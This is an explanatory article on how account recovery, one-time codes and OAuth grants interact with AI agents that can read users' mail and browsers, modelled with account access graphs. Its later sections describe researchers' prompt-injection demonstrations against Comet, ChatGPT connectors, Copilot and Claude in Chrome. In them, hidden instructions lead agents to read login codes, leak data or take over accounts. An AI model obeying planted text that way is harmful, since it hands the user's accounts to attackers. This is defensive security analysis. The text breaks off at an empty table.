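# Account recovery, one-time codes and access grants when AI agents act on users' accounts

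## Logins, account recovery and delegated access explained

Account recovery is how an online service gives people back an account they can no longer log in to, usually because they have forgotten a password or lost a phone. Like ordinary login, it relies on small pieces of evidence, such as a password, a six-digit code or a link in an email. Services designed most of these assuming that only the account owner would see or click them. Many account owners now share their mailbox and browser with an agent, which is software that uses an AI model to take actions on a user's behalf, such as reading mail or using websites. The effect of this sharing depends on what each piece of evidence does when no agent is involved.

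### One account from sign-up to recovery

Suppose Ines opens an account with a shop that prints photographs. She enters her email address and chooses a password. The shop emails her a short code to type in, which shows that whoever is signing up can read mail at that address. It stores the password as a salted hash, a scrambled form that it can use to check later attempts but not to work out the original. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Choong and colleagues (2025), makes such hashing compulsory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes these rules for federal agencies, so a photo shop may ignore them, but they set out precisely what each kind of secret is for.

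An authenticator is something that proves control of an account. Ines's first authenticator is her password, and a code generator on her phone would be another.

When Ines logs in, the shop checks her password once and gives her browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends back with every page request. Without it, she would have to type her password at each click. The cookie is a bearer credential, a secret that works for anyone who holds it, like a cloakroom ticket. On many sites, someone who copied Ines's cookie into another browser would be logged in as her without needing her password.

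Some months later the shop offers Ines a second factor, so that a stolen password alone no longer opens the account. The usual choice is a one-time code, a short code that works once and expires quickly. The shop can text it to her, or an app on her phone can generate it. NIST treats these as separate kinds of secret. A texted code shows control of the phone that received it, while a generated one shows possession of the device or app that holds the generator's key. A code that a service sends must have at least six digits, and the service may accept it only once, within ten minutes. NIST classes neither kind as resistant to phishing, because a person can type the code into a fake site, whose operator passes it on to the real one. Both kinds of code are evidence about a device, so the shop has to infer that Ines herself read the code. That inference is fairly safe as long as nobody else looks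 at her phone.

A passkey is a cryptographic login key held on a device or in a password manager and tied to one website. It leaves the user with nothing to read out or retype. When Ines uses her fingerprint to get into her bank's site, her phone may be using a passkey to sign a fresh challenge from the bank. The bank never receives the key itself, and the browser will not offer it to a look-alike address. Other services replace the password with a sign-in link, also called a magic link, which is sent by email and logs in whoever opens it. Newsletter sites often use these links.

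Two years later, Ines has forgotten her password for the photo shop. The shop cannot tell her what it was because it kept only the hash. Instead, it emails her a reset link, which lets anyone who opens it set a new password. A recovery channel is the mailbox, phone number, person or stored code through which a service restores access. Here it is Ines's mailbox, but it could also have been a sheet of recovery codes she printed at sign-up or an employee on the shop's helpline.

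NIST forbids services to email the codes that accompany an ordinary login, but it allows email for codes that confirm an address or recover an account. A mailbox that is too exposed for login codes may therefore still receive the code that restores the whole account. Some services let customers turn off email recovery. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about ChatGPT’s new Advanced Account Security features* describes a setting that turns off recovery by email and text message for a ChatGPT account, leaving backup passkeys, recovery keys and security keys (small hardware devices that hold a login key). OpenAI's support staff cannot help enrolled customers who lock themselves out.

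### How an agent gets access

Ines now wants an agent to order prints of her holiday photographs. The simplest way is to let it control a browser where she is already logged in to the shop. The agent needs no credential of its own, because the browser sends her session cookie with the agent's requests just as it does with hers. If the browser runs on her own computer, the agent's activity looks like Ines shopping from her usual IP address, perhaps a little faster than normal.

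The browser can also run on the AI company's machines, as OpenAI's cloud browser does. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that it saves cookies, but not the username and password, so that the agent can return to a session its owner opened earlier. Ines's session would then reach the shop from an unfamiliar location. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, which a site can check to confirm that they come from ChatGPT. A site that doesn't check the signature has to rely on the cookie and whatever it can infer from the traffic.

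Alternatively, Ines can let the agent log in with her password. She might paste it into the chat, or use a password manager that fills in the login form without showing the password to the model. The shop receives a correct password, possibly from a new device, and may also ask for a one-time code. It then issues a session cookie, which gives the agent the same access it would have had in a logged-in browser. The shop can't tell whether the model saw the password, but this matters a lot to Ines, because someone who tricks the model could get it to repeat what it has read.

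The remaining route is an OAuth grant, an account owner's permission for an application to use part of an account without the password. A user makes one by clicking "Allow" on a Google screen that lists the permissions an app is requesting. Google then issues the application an access token, a short-lived credential it presents with each request, and often a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. The access token is usually a bearer credential too. Each grant has a scope, the named set of actions it allows, such as reading mail but not sending it. Agent companies most often call the resulting link to another service a connector, but some call it an app or a plugin.

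With an OAuth grant, the service receives requests from a named application using Ines's permission. It can log those requests separately from hers, refuse any outside the scope, and let her withdraw the grant without changing her password. The agent's own settings are separate from the grant. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that these settings control when ChatGPT reads from a connected account or acts in it, but do not change the access the other service has granted. If Ines tells ChatGPT to ask before it sends mail, the permission recorded at Google stays as broad as it was.

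An OAuth grant is a form of delegation, which means acting under one's own identity with another person's permission. An agent that uses Ines's cookie or password is impersonating her, which means appearing to be her. Similarly, an office assistant can sign a letter in his own name "for Ines" or copy her signature. Copying it is impersonation even if she asked him to do it. Impersonation deprives her of a usable record. If the agent orders four hundred prints when she wanted forty, the shop's logs may show one customer doing everything, and neither she nor the shop can tell from them whether she or the agent placed the order.

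The line is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. When a cloud browser signs its requests while using Ines's cookie, the signature identifies the software, but the browser still acts in her name. Delegation can also be visible only to the service. When an agent sends a message through a Gmail grant, Google can tell which application sent it, but the recipient sees an email from Ines.

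### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in a page, email or file that an agent follows as if its user had written it. Suppose Ines asks her agent to turn an online recipe into a shopping list, and the recipe's author has hidden a line, in white letters on a white background, that asks any AI reader to add marshmallows. The agent receives her request and the page's contents as much the same kind of text and has no sure way to tell which instructions to follow, so it may add marshmallows to the list. This weakness matters far more when the agent can open her mail. Anthropic warns of hidden instructions in the store listing for its browser extension. OpenAI, as quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), concedes that its defenses reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it."

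### What current personal agents can reach

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. A dot works between conversations, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says it has its own computer and can use the apps its owner connects. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company's figure of "over 4,000 apps" and its explanation that a dot left alone reads the connected apps in the background, using tools that cannot change anything, to look for ways to help. A dot can therefore read a connected mailbox when its owner has not asked for anything.

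Dots have also been able to sign in to websites since December 2, 2026. Xcelcor reports that the login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, 1Password or the password manager on the owner's phone. The owner approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* adds that the browser asks permission before it visits a new site unless the owner changes that setting. The owner has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that each dot will also get an email address to which its owner can forward a thread. People who only want help with one message would then have less reason to connect their whole mailbox.

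Meta introduced its agent, Muse, in September 2026, initially for users in the United States. According to the technology site tbreak, Muse connects to email, calendars, shopping, health services and smart-home devices, and it can use a browser with credentials the user supplies when a service has no public interface for other software. A small photo shop would probably be one such service. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse can set up connections by itself when a public interface exists. It asks before sending an email or completing a purchase but carries out some "low-risk" tasks without asking. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) specifies that the user has previously authorized these tasks. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Engadget that users have to get "more and more comfortable with giving it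 access to more", which suggests that the company expects users to grant Muse broader permissions over time.

Claude in Chrome, from Anthropic, is an extension to the owner's own browser, so it can start with any account that browser is already logged in to. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists fifteen browser permissions that the user must grant at installation. Many are minor, such as playing a notification sound, but the ones that matter most for accounts let Claude read the text of web pages and let it click, type and take screenshots. On most paid plans, the side panel now starts in "Automatically approve" mode. In this mode, Claude keeps working, reviews each action for safety and pauses when something needs the owner's approval, though Anthropic calls the extension "still risky".

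At a login page, Claude can request the credential from 1Password, using a feature still in beta on Macs. The owner approves each request with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills in the form without revealing the password or one-time code to Claude. The feature doesn't protect codes sent outside 1Password. Claude could still see a code that the photo shop emails to Ines if her Gmail is open in a tab it can read.

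NIST has already dealt with a version of this problem among people. Its rules used to let account owners approve a login by comparing two codes and tapping a prompt. NIST no longer accepts that method because people approved without comparing the codes, sometimes just to stop a flood of prompts set off by an attacker. The owner must now transfer the code between the phone and the login page, in either direction, to show that they are actively taking part. An agent with access to both can transfer it just as well, which leaves open what a code, a link or a click on "Allow" proves when software can read it or press it.

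## Why access to one mailbox reaches other accounts

An agent that can read Ines's mailbox could use a reset link to get into her photo shop account. Many of her other accounts also send recovery messages to that mailbox. What an agent could do with her mail therefore depends on how all her accounts connect, and she can't see those connections from any single login page.

### Account access graphs

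*User account access graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović, Sasse and Basin, 2019) introduced a way to map these connections. Each graph has a node for each of a person's accounts, devices and credentials, with arrows from each node to whatever it helps open. Arrows of the same color leading to an account show what a person needs together, such as a password and a texted code, while a different color marks an alternative, such as a reset link.

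Each color represents one method of getting in, which requires every credential in a set. A locked phone might have two methods, one requiring the phone and a fingerprint and the other requiring the phone and a PIN. An account is therefore reachable if every credential in at least one of its methods is reachable.

The first round of applying the rule adds every account that a person or agent can open with what they already hold. A newly opened account may supply a credential for another one, so the rule is applied again until a round adds nothing. If R is the set of everything held or reached so far, an account joins R when R contains everything that one of its methods M requires, written M ⊆ R. The process ends because nothing leaves R and the number of accounts is finite, and it gives the same result whatever order the accounts are checked in.

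Strengthening one method therefore leaves the others as weak as before. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) scores an account's security on this basis. It gives each method the score of its strongest credential, because an intruder needs all of the method's credentials, and then gives the account the score of its weakest method.

In *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) say an account has a "backdoor" when a particular attacker can get in with the help of a recovery method but not through ordinary login alone. The shop's reset link creates a backdoor for someone who can read Ines's mail but doesn't know her passwords. In their graphs, they also separate an open mail session from full control of the mail account, since a mail service may ask for the password again before letting anyone change it. An agent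 with read-only access has much less than full control, but it can read a reset link.

### A worked example with six accounts

Suppose Ines has these six accounts:

| Account | Methods (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| Mail | Mail password and a texted code |
| Work chat | Code sent to her mailbox |
| Photo shop | Shop password; or a reset link sent to her mailbox |
| Bank | Bank password and a texted code |
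| Code hosting | Password and a code from the generator on her phone; or the agent's connector |
| The agent's own account | Sign-in link sent to her mailbox |

She never turned on the second factor the shop offered. The code hosting site, where she keeps her website's source code, will reset her password by email but still requires the generator's code afterwards. The agent's own account is her account with the AI company. It includes a connector to the code hosting site, but she has switched that connector off for the agent's current task.

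An account counts as reached if anyone, including an outsider, could log in to it or act in it. An agent that can only read mail can't enter a code, but it might pass the code to someone who can. That person doesn't have to wait for Ines to forget her password, because anyone who knows her email address can usually request a reset.

With no mail access and no browser, the agent holds none of the credentials in the table and reaches nothing.

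With read-only access to Ines's mail, the first round opens the work chat, the shop and the agent's own account. It also yields a new password for the code hosting site, but signing in there still requires a code from the generator on Ines's phone. In the second round, whoever has access to the agent's account switches the connector back on, which opens the code hosting site within the connector's scope. A third round opens nothing more. Ines's permission to read her mail is therefore enough to reach four of her six accounts. The bank and control of the mail account stay out of reach because both need a texted code.

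If the agent can also use her browser, it can get into all six accounts. She reads her mail in a separate program, but the browser is logged in to the shop and to a page that mirrors her phone's text messages. The browser has also saved her passwords for the mail account, the shop, the bank and the code hosting site. With both the passwords and the texted codes, the agent can get into the mail account and the bank in the first round, along with the three accounts it could reach without the browser. It can get into the code hosting site in the second round.

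Ines thinks of her password and her phone as separate things, but because her text messages are mirrored to this computer, she can reach both from the same browser. Her case is invented, but computers and phones tend to be central in real graphs too. Hammann and colleagues drew the graphs of 20 people they interviewed in 2020 and found that a device was the most central node for 14 of them. Their participants were mostly young and interested in information security, so other people's graphs may look different.

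### Which single change helps most

The same calculation shows what Ines would gain from changing one thing:

| Change | Accounts reached with read-only mail | Accounts reached with read-only mail and the browser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| Separate recovery mailbox that the agent cannot read | 0 | 3 |
| Passkey required for the agent's own account, even after a reset | 2 | 4 |
| Passkey required for the mail account | 4 | 5 |
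| Text messages no longer mirrored in the browser | 4 | 4 |

The separate mailbox gives the best result in both columns. Ines would have every service send its codes and links to a new address, which she protects with a passkey on her phone and never opens in the agent's browser. An agent that can read only her everyday mail would then find no codes or links there that let it into an account. An agent with access to the browser could still get into the mail account, the shop and the bank, because saved passwords and texted codes work without email.

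If she would rather change only one account, it should be the agent's own. Requiring a passkey there also closes the route to the code hosting site, whereas a passkey at the shop would protect only the shop. Turning off recovery by email and text message in ChatGPT's settings is a change of this kind.

A passkey on the mail account is a good idea because it keeps strangers out. It doesn't protect against an agent that only reads mail, since Ines has already given that agent access.

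The everyday mailbox must not be able to recover the separate one. Hammann and colleagues found three cases in which a participant's two mailboxes were recovery addresses for each other. If Ines set hers up like that, an agent reading the everyday mailbox could reach the separate one in the first round, and then the four accounts.

### How many services email alone can open

Many real services have worked like Ines's accounts, though the best-known count is now out of date. For *Email as a Master Key* (2018), Li, Wang and Sun went through the 500 most visited websites in the Alexa ranking and could examine account recovery at 239. Access to the registered mailbox was enough to reset the password at 213 of these, or 89.1%.

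A new password isn't always enough to log in, so they also excluded sites where an intruder would not know the username. They then logged in to each site daily for a week and returned three weeks later with a login that appeared to come from another country and another computer. Of the 239 sites, 14 blocked this login or asked for more proof. That left 194 sites, or 81.1%, where access to the mailbox was enough. The count includes sites that offered a second factor, because all of them left it off by default. None of the six financial sites allowed a password reset by email alone, much like Ines's bank.

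*The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2025) is a newer study that covers fewer sites but is more informative about second factors. The researchers tested 50 major websites by hand between August and October 2024. They wrote each site's login and reset methods as combinations of "and" and "or", then simplified these to find which credentials were enough on their own. This is essentially the reachability rule applied to one site at a time.

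Of the 50 sites, 49 allowed accounts protected by a single factor, and at 44 of those, someone could get into such an account using only the user's email. Eight of the 44 accepted an emailed code or link as an ordinary login, while the other 36 required a password reset first.

Turning on the second factor changes the result a lot. Of the 33 sites that offered one, 18 still reset the password by email alone. At 12 of these, the new password was not enough to open the account, as with Ines's code hosting site. At the other six, the mailbox could supply both the new password and the second factor, so the second factor did not protect the account from someone with access to the mailbox.

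A second factor therefore protects well against an agent that reads mail, provided the code goes somewhere other than the mailbox. However, only one of the 33 sites required customers to use one. Wang and colleagues counted sites, so their figures don't show how many accounts have a second factor switched on.

They also left out the automatic checks that some sites run on unusual logins, which would stop some intruders at the 44 sites. Those checks help less against an agent in Ines's own browser, because its requests come from the computer she always uses. Recovery can also be weaker from a familiar computer. Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues (2025), in *Lost & Found*, audited account recovery at 22 popular websites and found at least one security issue at each. One weakness they list is skipping the second factor when someone recovers an account from a device that the site already trusts.

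Passkeys don't yet solve this problem. None of the 50 sites that Wang and colleagues tested relied on passkeys alone, so each had another way in. Passkey logins can also be faulty. *The State of Passkeys* reports that 18 of 103 websites had critical flaws, the kind that let an attacker take over an account, delete its passkeys or lock out its owner.

Li and colleagues proposed having the mail provider protect recovery emails instead. Services would label these emails, and the provider would hide their contents until the reader passed a second check, such as a texted code. Other mail would open as usual. If all of Ines's services also labeled their login codes and sign-in links, an agent with read-only access to her mail could reach none of her accounts, rather than four. An agent that also had access to her browser could still reach all six, because it could read the texted code.

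### The agent's own account as a second hub

In the example, the agent's own account gave access only to the code hosting site. In practice, it may have many more connectors, since OpenAI's dots can connect to thousands of apps. Anyone who takes over the agent's account can use every connected service without logging in to it, because Ines has already approved the OAuth grants.

*Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome*, by the security company Zenity Labs, describes how the company's researchers took over a Claude account using a sign-in link in a mailbox that the browser agent could read. They also took over a Slack account and an X account, but they considered the Claude takeover the most damaging because it gave them the victim's entire chat history, every uploaded file and every connector, such as Gmail, Google Drive, Slack or GitHub.

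Gmail is the most important entry on that list because it creates a loop. Someone who can read the mailbox can get into the agent account through a sign-in link, and someone in the agent account can read the mailbox through a connector. Suppose a thief gets into Ines's agent account without using email, perhaps by copying a session cookie. The thief can use the connectors to read her mail and open the code hosting site, then use her mail to get into the work chat and the shop. These are the same four accounts that an agent with read-only mail could reach.

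If the user had a separate recovery mailbox and never connected it to the agent, this thief could reach only two accounts, the agent's own and the one on the code hosting site. But if she had ever pasted her shop password into a conversation with the agent, the thief could find it in the chat history and log in to the shop, wherever its reset links go.

The scope of each OAuth grant limits what the thief can do. A connector for editing code, for example, probably can't change the password of the code hosting account. Ines's settings inside the agent's account don't limit the thief, who can change them just as they could switch the disabled connector back on.

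All these counts also treat the graph as fixed. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues) extends the model so that people can add and remove credentials. For example, someone who gets into the shop account might replace Ines's recovery address with their own. Ines would then not get the shop account back by disconnecting the agent from her mailbox the next day.

### Was mail access always this powerful?

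The graph itself is not new, as readers who have shared a mailbox with an assistant may recognize. Wang and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which 80% of 150 websites already let people reset a password by email. A mail program with the same access as an agent holds the same credentials, so the rule gives the same result for both. But the rule finds only what someone could reach, not how likely anyone is to try or to succeed, and an agent changes both likelihoods.

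An AI agent can process Ines's email as fast as a mail program, which handles every message within seconds but only sorts and displays it. The agent can also be as open to persuasion as a human assistant, but the assistant reads slowly, stops work at night and can call Ines when a request looks odd. Anyone who knows Ines's address can send the agent text at any hour. NIST's ten-minute limit on one-time codes offers little protection because the agent needs only a few seconds to read a message.

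*I-HITL* (2026) gives an example of an agent that watches an inbox and has access to a digital wallet. An email convinces the agent that it is supposed to receive the codes for raising the wallet's spending limits. The code arrives in the same inbox, and the agent submits it. This one example shows that an agent can be misled this way, but not how often it would be. The paper also quotes a warning from the payments company Circle to wallet users: "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." Circle tells them to enter the code themselves.

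Text can steer an agent without looking like an order. In a test designed for *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), one model writes emails to an assistant that is allowed to send mail when it judges this appropriate. The emails contain no direct command and only imply that the necessary permission already exists. A filter that looks for commands would catch little. A person might well be fooled too, but an agent may read hundreds of such messages without its owner seeing any of them.

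Old welcome messages and receipts in a mailbox also reveal what accounts its owner has, and so can help an intruder decide where to start. An agent can easily search for these messages. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, describes software that builds a person's account access graph from sources such as their email archive.

With read-only access, the agent can't delete the reset email or any alert the shop sends afterwards, so Ines may still notice what has happened, though perhaps only after someone else has set the new password. If she also lets the agent delete messages, she could lose that warning.

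## Reset links and one-time codes in an inbox an agent can read

In the graph of Ines's accounts, a reset link is just an arrow from her mailbox to the photo shop. Real services make reset links and one-time codes hard to guess, let them expire and accept each one only once. These measures work well against people who can't read the message, but they do little against an agent that can.

### What a code or link proves

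If the shop emails Ines a code and someone enters it correctly, the shop knows only that this person can read her mail or is in touch with someone who can. The person may not be Ines. A reset link or sign-in link proves the same thing, except that the user clicks it instead of typing a code.

The code has to be random so that nobody else can predict it. If the shop numbered its codes in sequence, a thief could request one for his own account and work out which one Ines would get next. Links usually contain a much longer random string than codes, since nobody has to type them.

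The code also has to expire. Ines's mailbox may hold hundreds of old codes, and none of them should work for a thief who gets into it next year.

Accepting each code only once protects Ines if someone reads it over her shoulder, because she will normally use it first. It can also reveal an intruder, because a code from Ines's generator will fail if someone else has already used it. Temoshok and colleagues allow the service to warn her when this happens.

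Finally, the service has to limit attempts. Under NIST's rules, it must disable an authenticator after at most 100 wrong entries in a row, and agencies may set a lower limit. Any limit lets a stranger lock Ines out by entering wrong codes on purpose. To make this harder, NIST suggests a test that screens out bots, or a wait between attempts that grows from 30 seconds to as much as an hour.

### Why a longer code does not help

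A six-digit code has a million possible values, so k different guesses succeed with probability k/1,000,000. Five guesses have a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of including the right code, and 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

A thief who doesn't mind whose account he gets can make five guesses at each of 200,000 accounts and expect to get into one. He could also keep requesting new codes for Ines's account. If each code allowed five fresh guesses, he would have an even chance of getting in after about 139,000 codes. To prevent this, NIST says a new code must not reset the count of failed attempts.

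All of this assumes that the thief can't see the code. Let r be the chance that he can read it, perhaps because an agent passes it to him, and suppose that otherwise he makes five guesses. His chance of success is then

r + (1 − r) × 5/1,000,000.

If r is 1%, the total is about 1.0005%. With an eight-digit code, the total falls to about 1.000005%. The two extra digits make the code a hundred times harder to guess, but almost all of the risk comes from the code being read. If r is 100%, the attacker always succeeds, however long the code is.

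### NIST's objection to emailed codes

NIST bans emailing login codes for three reasons: the mailbox may be accessible with only a password, someone may intercept the message in transit, including at a mail server, and someone may reroute it, for example by tampering with the system that matches domain names to servers.

Ines's case illustrates the first reason. If the shop asks for her password and a code from her mailbox, and the mailbox needs only a password, an intruder needs two passwords and no device. He needs only one password if she has used the same one for both accounts.

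None of these reasons covers a reader whom Ines has let in herself. Even if she protected her mailbox with a passkey and her mail provider encrypted every message in transit, her agent would still read the code. NIST's earlier wording fits agents better. As quoted by the password-software company Specops, it excluded methods that "do not prove possession of a specific device", such as email. An agent running on an AI company's servers can read Ines's code while her phone and laptop are switched off.

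A code normally travels by a separate channel from the login, such as a text message. In the current text, NIST also accepts the two channels as separate when both end on the same device, provided the device doesn't leak information between them without the account owner's participation. An agent that copies a code from a messages tab into a login page carries information between the channels much as a leaking device would, but NIST's condition is about devices and doesn't mention agents.

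NIST's rules don't bind Slack or Claude, and both let people log in with a code or link sent by email. Both appear in the demonstrations below.

### A takeover in three steps

Zenity Labs found the same pattern in all three of the takeovers it carried out:

1. Someone requests a reset link, sign-in link or code for the victim's account.
2. The victim's agent, or code running through it, reads the message when it arrives.
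3. The attacker uses the link or code to complete the login.

Services can hinder the first step by asking for proof that the requester is human and by setting rate limits, which cap how many requests they accept for one account or from one source. These measures make it harder to attack thousands of accounts, but one takeover may need only one request, which looks like it came from a customer who has forgotten a password. In Zenity's attack on Slack, a second copy of Claude on the attacker's side made the request and got past the CAPTCHA, the test meant to keep software out.

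Hiding the message from the agent blocks the second step, no matter who made the request. The filter must cover subject lines and previews as well as the body, and recognize mail from every service Ines uses.

At the third step, a service can tie the link to the browser that requested it, for instance by setting a cookie there and rejecting the link in any browser without it. This stops a thief from using a sign-in link that Ines requested. It doesn't stop a thief who requests the link in his own browser, gets the agent to send it to him and opens it there. It also doesn't stop an agent that requests and opens the link in Ines's browser.

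Requiring a second factor after the reset, as Ines's code hosting site does, works in all of these cases, as long as the agent can't get that factor too.

### The flood of reset emails at X

An incident at the social network X showed how little the first step requires. On September 1, 2026, users began to receive password-reset emails and codes they hadn't asked for, in some cases repeatedly. Euronews' *X's new payments app X Money hit by mass hacking attempt* (2026) notes that X had opened its payments service to all Premium subscribers the day before. Mridul Singhai, an X engineer, said attackers seemed to believe that this gave them a way into accounts. X hasn't confirmed that the payments service caused the flood of emails and codes.

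The senders may have needed only a list of public usernames to submit in bulk to X's reset form. eSecurity Planet's *X Users Are Getting Flooded With Password Reset Emails After X Money* notes that they didn't necessarily need anyone's email address or password.

Completing a reset is harder, because X requires access to the mailbox or phone number on the account. IntelFusions' *X blames password reset flood on payments launch* (2026) therefore describes the flood as a probe rather than a compromise. X said it had found "no evidence of any breaches", and Arntz's *X Money rollout linked to password-reset attacks* (2026) reports that X had found no successful takeovers either.

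This is reassuring for people who read their own mail. But if an agent also reads it, every unwanted reset email means that somebody has already completed the first step of a possible attack. There is no sign that the people behind the X flood were targeting agents, but someone targeting agents could have started the same way.

X has a setting called password reset protection, which asks for further account information, such as an email address or phone number, before X sends a reset link or code. This would stop someone who knew only Ines's username, but not someone who also knew her email address, which she gives to every shop she buys from.

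A flood of reset messages can also do harm even if no reset is completed. Arntz warns that it may bury more important security alerts, help disguise scam emails, or push people into switching off security controls to stop the messages. An owner with an agent might instead ask it to deal with the messages, which would give the agent a reason to open each one.

Instagram users had received a similar wave of emails in January. In a statement quoted by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Instagram said it had fixed an issue that let an outside party request the emails. It also said nobody had breached its systems. This was separate from the Instagram takeovers that used an AI support assistant.

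### What researchers have demonstrated

Between August 2025 and August 2026, four companies published attacks that got private data out of a mailbox through a widely used AI product. The attacks differ in how many of the three steps the researchers carried out.

#### Perplexity Comet

Brave, which makes a web browser, tested Comet, the AI browser of the search company Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a user who asks Comet to summarize a Reddit page where one comment contains hidden instructions. Comet follows the instructions without any further action from the user. It finds the user's email address and requests a login code for the user's Perplexity account. It then reads the code in Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and posts the address and the code as a reply on Reddit.

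The agent performed the first two steps, and the attacker only had to collect the code and log in before it expired. The request and the login would have come from different browsers, so tying the code to the requesting browser would have helped. The target was also the agent's own account, the second hub in Ines's graph.

Brave reported the problem on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix within two days, which Brave found incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that a later fix had worked, so Brave published its findings on August 20. Further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*.

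The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* points out that Brave has a competing assistant, Leo, which faces similar difficulties. In a follow-up quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Brave called prompt injection "a systemic challenge" for AI browsers in general.

#### ChatGPT's connectors

Attacks can also work without a browser. In 2025, the security company Radware showed that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's research tool leak Gmail data. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. OpenAI also restricted how ChatGPT could use web addresses, because attackers had used them to carry stolen data. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around that restriction.

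An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for ChatGPT. When the user later asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, it reads those instructions along with the rest of the mail and sends private data to the attacker. The data leaves from OpenAI's servers, so the user can't see it leave. In another version, a shared file plants instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then repeats the leak each time the user sends a message, even in a new chat.

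This second version is a greater threat to one-time codes. A code that lasts ten minutes will often expire before Ines next asks ChatGPT about her mail. ChatGPT is much more likely to read the code in time if it follows the planted instructions whenever she sends a message, or if her agent reads mail in the background.

In its demonstration, Radware took over ChatGPT's behavior and stole mailbox data, but it didn't show a stolen code or a completed login. TechRadar's headline, *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, therefore goes further than the demonstration.

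Radware submitted its report to the Bugcrowd platform on September 26, 2025, and Bugcrowd confirmed four days later that the attack could be reproduced. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 81 days after the report. TechRadar notes that Radware did not explain how OpenAI fixed it. Radware (2026) announced the flaw publicly on January 8.

#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that put an instruction to Copilot's search function in a link instead of an email. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious sites would have let it through. One click made Copilot search the user's mailbox and send an email's subject line to the attacker's server.

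In Varonis's example, that subject line contained a security code. Many services put the code there so that people can read it in a notification without opening the message. Software that only lists a mailbox's subject lines can read it too, so a filter that hides the email's body would not have hidden the code. Services could avoid this exposure by moving the code into the body.

Varonis, a data-security company, says the flaw could lead to account takeover but demonstrated only the second step. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. It gave the flaw an official identifier on June 4, 2026, and rated it critical, according to The Next Web. Varonis published its account on June 15.

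#### Claude in Chrome

Zenity carried out all three steps on three services. In Zenity's *Claude in Chrome*, the victim asks Claude to summarize recent emails, one of which contains hidden instructions. Claude provides the summary, but the instructions also lead it to run the attacker's code in the victim's browser, where the code can read Gmail.

The takeovers differed mainly in where each step happened. For Slack, the request came from the attacker's side. Code running in the victim's browser found the confirmation code in Gmail and sent it to the attacker, who entered it. For X, a code from the mailbox completed a password reset, which also opened a logged-in session. For Claude.ai, the attacker's code requested a sign-in link from inside the victim's browser and used it there. Nobody had to click the link, because the random string in it was enough to sign in.

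Tying the login to the browser that requested it would not have stopped the Slack or Claude takeovers, because each began and ended in the same browser. A second factor kept outside the browser could have stopped all three takeovers if the services had required one.

The attack also worked in the mode where Claude asks before acting. The tool that ran the code didn't need the user's approval for each site, so the victim saw no approval request.

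Zenity sent Anthropic its first report on December 27, 2025, and a second one, covering the account takeovers, on January 12, 2026. HackerOne, which handles such reports, closed the second as a duplicate the next day. On January 27, the first report received the status "Informative", which HackerOne uses for reports that contain useful information but don't call for a fix. Anthropic said the same day that the second was ineligible for its disclosure program. When Zenity published the work in August 2026, it wrote that the weaknesses persisted, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described them as unpatched.

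#### How strong the evidence is

Radware, Varonis and Zenity sell security products and Brave makes a rival to Comet, so all four have a reason to make their findings sound dramatic. But Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft each changed a product in response, which strongly suggests that the flaws were real. The main evidence for the Claude takeovers is Zenity's own description and videos.

The demonstrations also provide little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. Radware reports a 100% success rate for one version of its attack but not the number of attempts, and the other demonstrations include no success rate.

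### Attacks on real victims

None of the four companies reports that anyone has used its attack on a real victim, so the known cases of this kind of takeover are researchers' demonstrations on accounts they controlled or set up for the purpose.

This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A reset made with a correct code looks like one made by an owner who forgot a password, and Ines might blame a later loss on an ordinary stolen password. An agent that works inside a session she has already opened is even harder to notice because, as the Cloud Security Alliance observes, there is no unusual login to set off an alert.

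Criminals have broken into AI users' accounts by a simpler route than the mailbox. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) reports that malware on users' computers had stolen their Claude login sessions, which the thieves used to get into the accounts and consume the owners' usage quotas. Such thefts need no reset link or code, so they don't show whether criminals also break in through the mailbox.

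### How codes, apps and passkeys compare

The safest authenticator for Ines depends on where her agent works. The table shows what an agent could obtain or use if someone misled it.

| Authenticator | Agent reads the mailbox | Agent controls the phone | Agent controls the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
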